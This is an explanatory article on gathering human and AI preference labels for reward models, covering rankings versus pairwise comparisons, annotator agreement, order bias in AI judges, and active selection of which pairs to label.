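Ranking needed far fewer questions than picking in the simulations, but with four words per question it saves no time. Multiplying the fitted times by the simulated number of questions gives 55 minutes of labelling to reach 75% accuracy with ranking and 51 minutes with picking. Simple positive-or-negative labels would take 95 minutes. Longer lists should favour ranking, because its estimated information per second kept rising up to ten words, the largest set considered, while the estimate for picking peaked at three.

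How much time comparing saves over rating also depends on the material. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight participants took about ten seconds per judgment whether they rated captions or compared them. The paper contrasts this with an art-evaluation task in which a rating took 27 seconds and a comparison took ten. The paper's explanation is that comparison saves more time when the judgment needs more thought.

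### How often people agree

The annotators in the study of long answers spent seven minutes on each pair but agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.47 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) reports the same value on a similar measure for five people who each judged 120 pairs of answers. On 63% of the pairs these five people judged differently, the disagreement was between a tie and a clear preference. When two annotators both preferred one of the answers, their average kappa was 0.68. Much of the disagreement was therefore about whether a difference was worth reporting.

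Individual annotators are also inconsistent. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for cases where one annotator had scored nearly identical material more than once. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot responses, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of cases. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In a dataset of harm ratings, 29% of scores for prompts with the same meaning differed by more than 15 points. A ranking avoids comparing scores from different occasions, but the annotator may still have no settled preference.

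### When ratings and comparisons disagree

Rating five responses separately takes only five judgments and yields a rough ranking. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested whether such ratings lead to the same preferences as direct comparison. Thirteen crowdworkers rated short answers from 1 to 7, and thirteen others compared the same answers in pairs, with ties allowed. Across 500 pairs, the preferences implied by the ratings disagreed with the direct comparisons 58% of the time, or 59.4% in the paper's detailed table.

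Most of these disagreements involved a tie. In 45% of all pairs, either the ratings or the comparisons produced a tie while the other produced a winner, and in 14% they produced opposite winners. Different people gave the ratings and the comparisons, so some of the disagreement would have occurred anyway. When Bansal and colleagues checked one person's comparisons against the majority of three others, they agreed 62.7% of the time, counting a tie against a winner as half an agreement. By the same rule, ratings and comparisons agreed 63.1% of the time. This is less alarming than 58% disagreement suggests, although the 63.1% figure is based on three people's combined judgments on each side, which should have raised agreement.

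The format does matter for a single judge. GPT-3.5's ratings and comparisons disagreed on 58% of 42,000 pairs, again mostly over ties, with opposite winners in only 9%. The evaluation format also affected which reward model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people compared the chosen responses with a fixed opponent's answers, the comparison-trained model raised the win rate by 11.2 points and the rating-trained model by 5.3. When people rated the answers instead, the comparison-trained model gained 4.3 points and the rating-trained model 5.0. Collecting the comparisons cost $600, and collecting the ratings cost $150.

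### What this means for the middle of a ranking

The disputed pairs tended to be close. When the ratings implied a winner, they were further apart on average if the direct comparison agreed. *SABER-Math* (2026) found a similar pattern in judgments of mathematics search results. An AI judge agreed with people on 78.0% of all pairs and on 86.3% of those far apart in the ranking.

A labeller's top and bottom choices are thus more trustworthy than their ordering of the responses in between. In the five-response example, the Bradley-Terry model gives a 93% chance of preferring A to E but only a 55% chance of preferring B to C. It makes sense to let labellers tie close responses such as B and C, as the InstructGPT instructions did. The tie still records that A beat both and that both beat E. Those comparisons contain most of the information, and forcing an order between B and C mainly adds a noisy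 label.

For long lists, developers can save effort by identifying only the best and worst responses and leaving the middle unsorted. With 16 responses, this takes 22 comparisons, less than half the number needed for a full ranking. The 14 middle responses should stay in the training data.

### Rankings and pairs with equal numbers of judge calls

An AI judge can rank several items in one call, so a developer can vary the number of items per call while keeping the number of calls fixed. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, from August 2026, does this for visual reward learning in robotics. A vision-language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, ranked three, four or five images of a simulated robot arm by progress on the task. The paper compares training a reward model on each whole ranking, using the Plackett-Luce loss, with training it on the same ranking split into pairs. It also includes two methods that show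 the judge only two images at a time. One of these, RL-VLM-F, makes two calls per pair, first for a written analysis and then for the label.

The table gives the share of final test episodes, in percent, in which the robot succeeded, averaged over five runs.

| Training data | Calls per round | Open drawer | Close door | Press button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 4 | 89 | 39 | 38 |
| Pairs, RL-VLM-F | 8 | 92 | 39 | 28 |
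| Rankings of 3, joint | 4 | 74 | 40 | 22 |
| Rankings of 3, split | 4 | 83 | 44 | 36 |
| Rankings of 4, joint | 4 | 86 | 48 | 41 |
| Rankings of 4, split | 4 | 84 | 52 | 45 |
| Rankings of 5, joint | 4 | 81 | 54 | 26 |
| Rankings of 5, split | 4 | 89 | 47 | 7 |

Longer rankings did not consistently help. Averaged over the three tasks, rankings of four reached 58% with joint training and 60% with split training, compared with 55% for pairs, but the standard errors of individual results were as high as 22 points. Joint and split training did not differ significantly either. The largest gap, 26% against 7% on the button-pressing task, had a p-value of 0.045 before correction for multiple tests and 0.405 after.

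Another test on the drawer task used a quarter as many judge calls, with the judge ranking three images once per round instead of comparing four pairs. Joint training succeeded 49% of the time, against 89% with four pairs. The comparison slightly misstates the value of a ranking, since a ranking of three holds only about as much information as 2.3 independent pairs. None of this transfers easily to chat, because a judge can take in five images of a drawer at once but has to read five long answers carefully. A chat reward model also has to cover many kinds of prompt instead of one task.

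### Order effects in AI judges

A capable judge can rank several responses well in a single call. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had GPT-4o rank six responses to each MT-Bench prompt. The pairwise preferences implied by these rankings matched unanimous human judgments 86.8% of the time, about as often as when GPT-4o judged each pair separately in both orders, which would take 30 calls for six responses. Making it write out every pairwise preference before the list lowered accuracy to 83.7%. But the direct list was the format most sensitive to the order in which the responses appeared.

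AI judges' sensitivity to order can be severe. In preliminary tests for *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (2026), two judges ranked sets of five responses shown in random order. Qwen 72B ranked the first response shown last in 4% to 72.5% of cases, depending on the task. For Llama 70B, the range was 13% to 39%. If order had no effect, the rate would be about 20%. A pipeline that used such rankings to build best-versus-worst pairs would often reject a response because it was shown first.

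Random ordering keeps this error from favouring one source of responses, but it leaves the labels noisy. The developer can ask about a pair twice, once in each order, but five responses have 120 possible orders. Rotating the list so that each response appears once in every position takes five calls, half as many as judging each of the ten pairs once. The rankings may still be inconsistent after rotation. In a study of recommendation lists, *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (Bito, Ren and He, 2026) found that reducing the average advantage of certain positions did not guarantee consistent rankings.

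Shorter formats have order effects too. *OSCAR* (2026) describes a judge that chose the first of two responses in more than 99% of judgments when shown each pair in both orders. Scoring responses one at a time avoids this problem, but the order of the options in the scoring rubric can still affect the results. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), changing that order changed which response ranked first for 21% to 38% of prompts, even with the judge that had the lowest average bias.

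### ResponseRank: more from the same comparisons

A developer can also collect ordinary pairs and try to learn how strong each preference was. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) ranks comparisons, instead of responses, by preference strength. People tend to choose faster when they have a stronger preference, so the method uses response time as a signal of strength. Because some labellers are faster than others, it compares times only within a group, such as one person's labels.

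Suppose a labeller prefers A to E after two seconds, A to C after four and B to C after nine. ResponseRank infers that the score gap between A and E should be the largest and the gap between B and C the smallest. Let $d_i$ be the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, with the $m$ comparisons in a group numbered from strongest to weakest. The loss is

$$L=-\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\frac{e^{d_i}}{1+\sum_{j=i}^{m}e^{d_j}}$$

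This is the Plackett-Luce loss with an extra item ranked last and its score fixed at zero. The extra item contributes the 1 in the denominator and pushes every gap to be positive, so the model learns the direction of each preference as well as its strength. With only one comparison in a group, the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry loss. The loss depends only on the order of the times, which limits the effect of a labeller taking a break.

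In simulations with artificial response times, ResponseRank matched the performance of the Bradley-Terry loss with 61% to 83% as much data. Real response times did not help on MultiPref, a dataset of text preferences with four annotations per comparison. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the time annotators spent on MultiPref's extra questions obscured the signal. Using annotators' own statements of whether a preference was slight or clear raised the score on the RewardBench 2 benchmark by 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

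Agreement among the four annotators worked much better as a measure of strength. It raised the benchmark score by 3.0 points, and the method matched the ordinary loss with about 30% fewer pairs, but each pair needed four labels. A developer who would otherwise collect one label per pair might do better to use the other three on new pairs, and the experiment doesn't compare these options. The method is easier to justify when a dataset already contains repeated labels that training ignores.

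### When to add another response

When the responses have equal scores, adding a third response to a ranking gives as much information as 1.33 independent pairs. A fourth adds 1.5 pairs' worth and a fifth 1.6. An extra response is therefore a better use of labelling time if reading and placing it takes less than 1.33 to 1.6 times as long as labelling a new pair, depending on how many responses are already ranked.

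With the reading times assumed earlier, a fresh pair takes 200 seconds. If the labeller remembers the first two responses, a third takes at most 100 seconds, including 60 to read it and up to two decisions to place it. Rereading both would raise this to 220 seconds, still within the limit of 267. A fifth response may exceed its limit of 320 seconds, since it takes 360 if the labeller has to reread all four earlier ones. Ranking is therefore most worthwhile when the prompt is long and the responses are short enough to remember and differ visibly in quality. It is also worthwhile when prompts are expensive to obtain, for example because the labeller has to write them.

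The calculation leaves out the value of varied prompts. A new prompt can give a reward model data on a subject that more responses to the old prompt would not cover. Meta showed labellers only two responses at a time when collecting data for Llama 2, mainly for this reason. Longer rankings may also tire labellers and make their later choices less accurate than the Plackett-Luce model assumes.

These studies timed labellers ranking single words and comparing long answers, but not ranking long answers, so the point at which rereading cancels the time saved by ranking is unknown. Finding it would require giving labellers equal paid time for rankings and for pairs on new prompts, then comparing the models trained on each, which none of the studies did.

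## Simulated-feedback experiments: choosing which pair to label

A developer who can collect only one comparison per prompt can still sample many responses and choose which two to show the labeller. A reward model trained on these comparisons then scores the rest, so the policy can train on unlabelled responses. The developer has to choose the pair before any label exists, whereas *AMPO* selects responses after scoring all of them.

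Each selection rule picks different pairs, so testing several rules with human labellers would mean buying a new set of labels for each. Researchers therefore mostly use a reward model or an AI judge instead.

### One comparison from 16 responses

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind report, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that had previously received only imitation training. They used 200,000 different prompts and collected one comparison per prompt, in batches of 64. A larger reward model, built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, simulated the labeller. It scored both responses, and the Bradley-Terry formula converted the scores into the probability that the first would be preferred. The software then picked the winner at random according to that probability, so the lower-scoring response sometimes won.

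In the full method, the policy samples 16 responses to each prompt, which form 120 possible pairs. To find the most useful pair, the method uses an ensemble of 100 small networks attached to the reward model. They all receive the same internal representation of a response, but each gives its own score. Each member sums the outputs of two networks, one with fixed random weights and one that is trained. The fixed networks make the members' scores differ at the start. Training brings the scores closer on responses similar to those already compared, but they still differ on other responses.

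Each member $z$ predicts the probability that one response beats another. The software asks about the pair for which these predictions vary most:

$$\arg\max_{y,y'}\ \text{Var}_z\big[P_z(y\succ y'\mid x)\big]$$

This rule favors pairs on which the members' predictions differ most, which aren't always the pairs closest to a coin flip. If every member gives B a 55% chance of beating C, the variance is zero, even though the predicted outcome is nearly even. If half the members give B a 90% chance and half give it 10%, the average is 50% but the variance is 0.16, and a label would show which half is closer to the truth.

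One prompt was to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The lowest-variance pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the highest-variance pair was "positive" and "Neutral." The rule therefore also avoids labeling near-duplicates.

### Training on pairs without labels

After each batch of 64 choices, the method updates the reward model and then the policy. For each labelled prompt, the policy trains on the pair that the labeller saw and on the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 responses. The policy then samples 16 responses to each of 64 more prompts, which are unlabelled, and trains on two pairs from each prompt, matching the highest-scoring response with the lowest and the second-highest with the second-lowest. Only about a quarter of the pairs in an update have a label, and even for those, the update uses the reward model's predicted probability,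 not the label.

For a response $y$ compared with $y'$, the main part of the update is

$$\Big(P(y\succ y'\mid x)-\tfrac12+\epsilon\Big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Each pair enters in both orders. In the running example, A has a 93% chance of beating E, so without $\epsilon$ the weights would be +0.43 for A and −0.43 for E. These sum to zero, as DPO's do, so both responses could become less probable. The small positive constant $\epsilon$, which the paper calls an affirmative nudge, prevents this, much as the likelihood term does in group-wise losses. If $\epsilon$ were 0.05, the weights would be +0.48 and −0.38.

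Without the nudge, the policy improved for a while during online training and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues could avoid the collapse by lowering the learning rate or reverting to an earlier version of the policy, but both gave worse results than the nudge. A separate penalty keeps the policy close to a moving average of its recent parameters rather than to a fixed reference model.

### Four algorithms and a tenfold saving

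The experiment compared the full method, called information-directed exploration, with three alternatives.

| Method | When the policy changes | Pair that gets a label | Pairs the policy trains on, per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline RLHF | After all labels are in | Two random samples from the original model | One random pair |
| Periodic RLHF | After every 25,600 labels, restarting from the original model | Two random samples from the latest policy | One random pair |
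| Online RLHF | After every 64 labels | Two of 16 samples, at random | The labelled pair and three chosen by reward |
| Information-directed exploration | After every 64 labels | The most uncertain pair among 16 samples | The labelled pair and three chosen by reward |

The measure of success was the simulated labeller's average preference for the trained policy over the original model on 1,000 new prompts. With fewer than 20,000 choices, information-directed exploration matched offline RLHF trained on 200,000. Earlier work on choosing pairs had reported cutting the number of choices needed by a factor of two to five, on narrower sets of prompts.

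This saving doesn't require generating more responses. The full method samples 32 responses per label, or 640,000 for 20,000 labels. Offline RLHF samples two responses per prompt for labelling and two more for training the policy, or 800,000 for 200,000 labels. At Lambert's estimate of one dollar per human label, using 180,000 fewer labels would save $180,000.

The paper's more striking figure, a 1,000-fold gain at one million labels, is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted the win rate of each method after $n$ choices with the curve

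$$w(n)=1-0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

and read off how many labels offline RLHF would need to catch up. The answer is a billion, which is 5,000 times as many as the experiment used. For the gain to grow from 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at a million, the exponent $b$ has to be about 2.2 times as large for the new method as for offline RLHF. A small error in either exponent would change the projection a great deal.

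### What caused the gain

The information-directed method differs from the online method in how it chooses the pair to label and in its slightly larger scoring network. The larger network did not help the other methods, so the gap between the two curves is a fair measure of the effect of pair selection. The information-directed curve is the highest of the four, and Asghari and colleagues credit both online learning and uncertainty-guided selection with enormous gains. However, they quantify the label savings only for the full method compared with offline RLHF.

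The gap between offline and online RLHF is harder to interpret because several things change at once. The online policy supplies fresh responses for labelling, gets the nudge, trains on extreme pairs from 16 samples and uses extra prompts without labels. The experiment did not isolate the effect of the unlabelled responses. The closest test removed the reward model and updated the policy directly from the choices. This did somewhat better than offline RLHF but much worse than the full online method. Without a reward model, the policy can't learn from unlabelled pairs, so the result is consistent with those pairs mattering, but removing the reward model also changes much else.

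The amount of policy training may also differ. The description implies that offline RLHF updates the policy once per batch of labels, so a run with 20,000 choices would make about 310 updates and a run with 200,000 would make about 3,100. Offline RLHF could therefore appear to need more labels partly because it needs more training. A developer could check this by fitting a reward model to 20,000 choices and then training the policy on the other 180,000 prompts without more labels.

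### Nine rules for building a dataset

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared rules for choosing which pairs of responses to label when building reusable datasets. Thirty open models of 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters answered the UltraFeedback prompts. An ensemble of 20 small networks on top of an existing reward model gave each response a score and an uncertainty range. The rule being tested then picked two responses, and a large Qwen model judged which was better.

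Five of the nine rules use the ensemble. InfoMax picks the pair with the widest uncertainty about which response wins. DTS draws a random score for each response from its range, picks the response with the highest score, and draws again to find a second strong response. MaxMinLCB also selects strong responses, using cautious estimates of their chances of winning. The two new rules pick contrasting responses instead. DRTS pairs the highest-scoring response from one random draw with the lowest-scoring response from another, while DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest lead that the ranges allow.

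The researchers used each dataset to train an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The last two columns give the gain over the starting model in percentage points, averaged over four benchmarks for DPO and measured on RewardBench 2 for the reward model.

| Rule | Responses judged per prompt | Average quality, chosen / rejected (1–5) | DPO | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
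| Two at random | 2 | 4.5 / 3.6 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Best of four and a random other | 4 | 4.7 / 3.8 | 3.6 | 28.7 |
| Best and worst of 30 | 30 | 4.9 / 1.6 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| Large Qwen model over small one | 0 | 4.5 / 2.9 | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| InfoMax | 2 | 3.7 / 3.2 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| DTS | 2 | 4.9 / 4.6 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| MaxMinLCB | 2 | 4.9 / 4.7 | 1.6 | 23.0 |
| DRTS | 2 | 4.8 / 2.0 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 4.7 / 2.1 | 12.0 | 33.9 |

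InfoMax is the method most similar to the DeepMind rule, yet it tied for the worst DPO result. The two findings are compatible. The DeepMind method uses the uncertain pair mainly to teach the reward model and trains the policy mostly on pairs with a large difference in reward, whereas DPO trains the policy on the uncertain pair itself. InfoMax often picked erratic answers from small models, so even its chosen responses averaged only 3.7. DTS and MaxMinLCB instead paired two excellent responses, which gave DPO little contrast.

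DRTS and DeltaUCB did about as well as choosing the best and worst of 30 responses, but needed only two responses judged. Their advantage is solid for DPO but may not be for reward models. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated the process with five random seeds, DRTS averaged 11.4 points for DPO and 27.7 for the reward model, and DeltaUCB averaged 10.1 and 28.2. The reward-model averages are about the same as the 27.8 from random pairs. The researchers had tuned the rules separately for DPO and reward models, which may explain some of the drop.

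The comparison also lacks a rule that picks the highest- and lowest-scoring responses according to the existing reward model, ignoring uncertainty, so it doesn't show how much the ensemble adds to a reward model that was already good. The gains depend on having bad responses to choose from. DRTS gained only 1.7 points when the pool contained just the 15 largest models, compared with 9.0 when it contained the five largest and five smallest.

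With SimPO instead of DPO, the two new rules lost most of their lead over random pairs. Random pairs gained 16.6 points and DRTS 18.1, a difference about as large as the variation between seeds. The large-over-small Qwen pairs, which had done best with DPO, gained 14.5. InfoMax and MaxMinLCB still did much worse than random pairs, gaining only 1.3 and 0.7 points.

With DPO, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by the two new rules outperformed 60,000 random pairs. Using 10,000 chosen pairs would save money with human labellers but not with an AI judge. Generating 30 responses to every prompt took about 600 GPU-hours, and judging them all took another 600. At those rates, generating 30 responses to each of 10,000 prompts, choosing a pair with the ensemble and judging only that pair would take about 110 GPU-hours, compared with roughly 80 to generate and judge 60,000 random pairs. Human labels at a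 dollar per pair would cost $50,000 less for the chosen pairs than for the random ones.

### Close pairs or clear ones

If the aim is a reward model that orders every pair correctly, a clear winner teaches little. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, proposed asking about pairs whose winner is still in doubt. Let $\hat g$ be the estimated score gap of a pair and $D$ its margin of error. Their simpler algorithm labels the pair with the largest

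$$D-|\hat g|$$

Suppose one pair has an estimated gap of 2.0 with a margin of 1.5, and another has a gap of 0.2 with a margin of 0.5. The first gap lies between 0.5 and 3.5, so the winner is already known. The second lies between −0.3 and 0.7, so either response could be better, and Zhao and Jun's rule selects that pair for labeling. A rule based only on uncertainty would choose the first pair because its margin is wider.

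They show how much this can save in an artificial case with $d$ unrelated pairs, where one pair has a small gap $\varepsilon$ and the rest have a gap of 1. A rule that reduces uncertainty evenly needs a number of labels proportional to $d/\varepsilon^2$, because it keeps collecting labels for pairs that are already settled. Their rule needs about $d+1/\varepsilon^2$. With 100 pairs and a small gap of 0.1, that is 200 labels instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

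Zhao and Jun also tested the rule on recorded human choices from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The algorithm chose which labels to reveal in batches of 50 and trained a linear layer on top of a frozen Gemma model. Over 50 runs, it predicted held-out human choices more accurately than five alternatives. The resulting reward models were also better at picking the best of eight new responses, as scored by two other reward models, though some differences were within the margin of error.

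This is the strongest evidence here for uncertainty-based selection with real labels. However, the pool was fixed and had only one pair per prompt, so the algorithm chose which prompts to label, not which two of 16 responses to compare. The theory also assumes that relabeling a close pair gives an independent answer, whereas a recorded dataset has only one answer per pair.

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, recommend a balance between close and clear pairs. A label on a close pair such as B and C carries more information than one on a clear pair such as A and E. The information also grows with the distance between the two responses' internal representations, so the ideal pair differs a lot in content and only moderately in quality. They tested eight rules for choosing pairs on two datasets and three language models, and two that applied this principle to the reward model's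 last layer worked best.

Oh and colleagues found no such benefit when they trained policies directly with online DPO. Their rule picked prompts with varied responses, then pairs with a large gap in implicit score. It did not raise win rates meaningfully above random pairing, and each cycle took about 20 times as long, though it prevented some collapses in the weakest model. The study used no ensemble and no model above 7 billion parameters, so it is stronger evidence against this rule than against the DeepMind approach.

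### Comparing answers to different prompts

The two responses in a comparison need not answer the same prompt. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that the Bradley-Terry model works for any two prompt-response combinations. A labeller could judge whether one response answers its question better than another response answers a different question.

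They argue for comparing responses to different prompts because labellers make fewer mistakes when scores are further apart. Scores tend to differ more across prompts because the prompts' average scores also vary. In one of their examples, scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and labellers get 67.5% of same-prompt comparisons right. If the prompts' averages also have a standard deviation of 1, labellers get 72.5% of comparisons across prompts right.

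More accurate labels aren't necessarily more useful, however. Part of the extra gap comes from differences between the prompts, and learning that a model answers easy questions better than hard ones doesn't help to choose between two answers to the same question. Ordinary DPO also can't use comparisons across prompts, because the correction for the prompt cancels only when both responses share the same prompt.

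Sun and colleagues used reward models to label 40,000 comparisons, trained new reward models on them, and used the new models to pick the best of 500 responses. Comparing responses to different prompts gave better results than comparing responses to the same prompt. The advantage was large when the same-prompt pairs were the two middle responses of ten, and shrank when they were the best and worst of ten. Random pairs had score gaps similar to those of the middle pairs. Choosing same-prompt responses that differ more may therefore bring much of the benefit of comparing across prompts.

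In a later test, the same three researchers (Shen and colleagues) reported that comparisons across prompts also made active selection more label-efficient. The evidence from people is less encouraging. In *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (2024), human raters agreed with one another 69.5% of the time on same-prompt comparisons and 68% of the time on cross-prompt comparisons. Agreement should have been higher across prompts if people found those comparisons easier. Simulated labellers may be misleading here because a reward model trained only on same-prompt comparisons has not learned how scores for different prompts should relate.

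### Where people differ from simulated labellers

The DeepMind experiment used the same reward model to supply the training choices and grade the result, so the win rates may partly reflect that model's peculiarities, which can be substantial. In *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026), a reward model's labels matched the majority of human judges in 71.4% of cases. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, the AI judge agreed with human annotations 62.7% of the time on AlpacaEval data.

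The simulated labeller's mistakes also follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. They depend only on the score gap and are independent of each other. People's mistakes can be less regular. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten participants repeat their judgments after three days, and they preferred the same response in only 68% of 75 comparisons. Slight preferences were the least consistent. A rule that selects uncertain pairs could therefore give people more of the comparisons they judge least reliably.

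Those questions may also take people longer to answer. A simulated labeller spends the same time on every pair, so an experiment that counts labels can't show whether a tenth of the labels means a tenth of the work. A single reward model also doesn't reproduce a group of people with different tastes, who may still disagree however many labels the developer collects.

Waiting for human labels is a further obstacle. With updates after every 64 labels, collecting 20,000 labels takes about 313 rounds. If 64 people worked at once and each took 200 seconds per comparison, the labelling would take about 17 hours, not counting the updates. A team that returned one batch a day would need more than ten months. Larger batches would be quicker, but Asghari and colleagues note that updating the policy during data collection helps less when the updates are less frequent.
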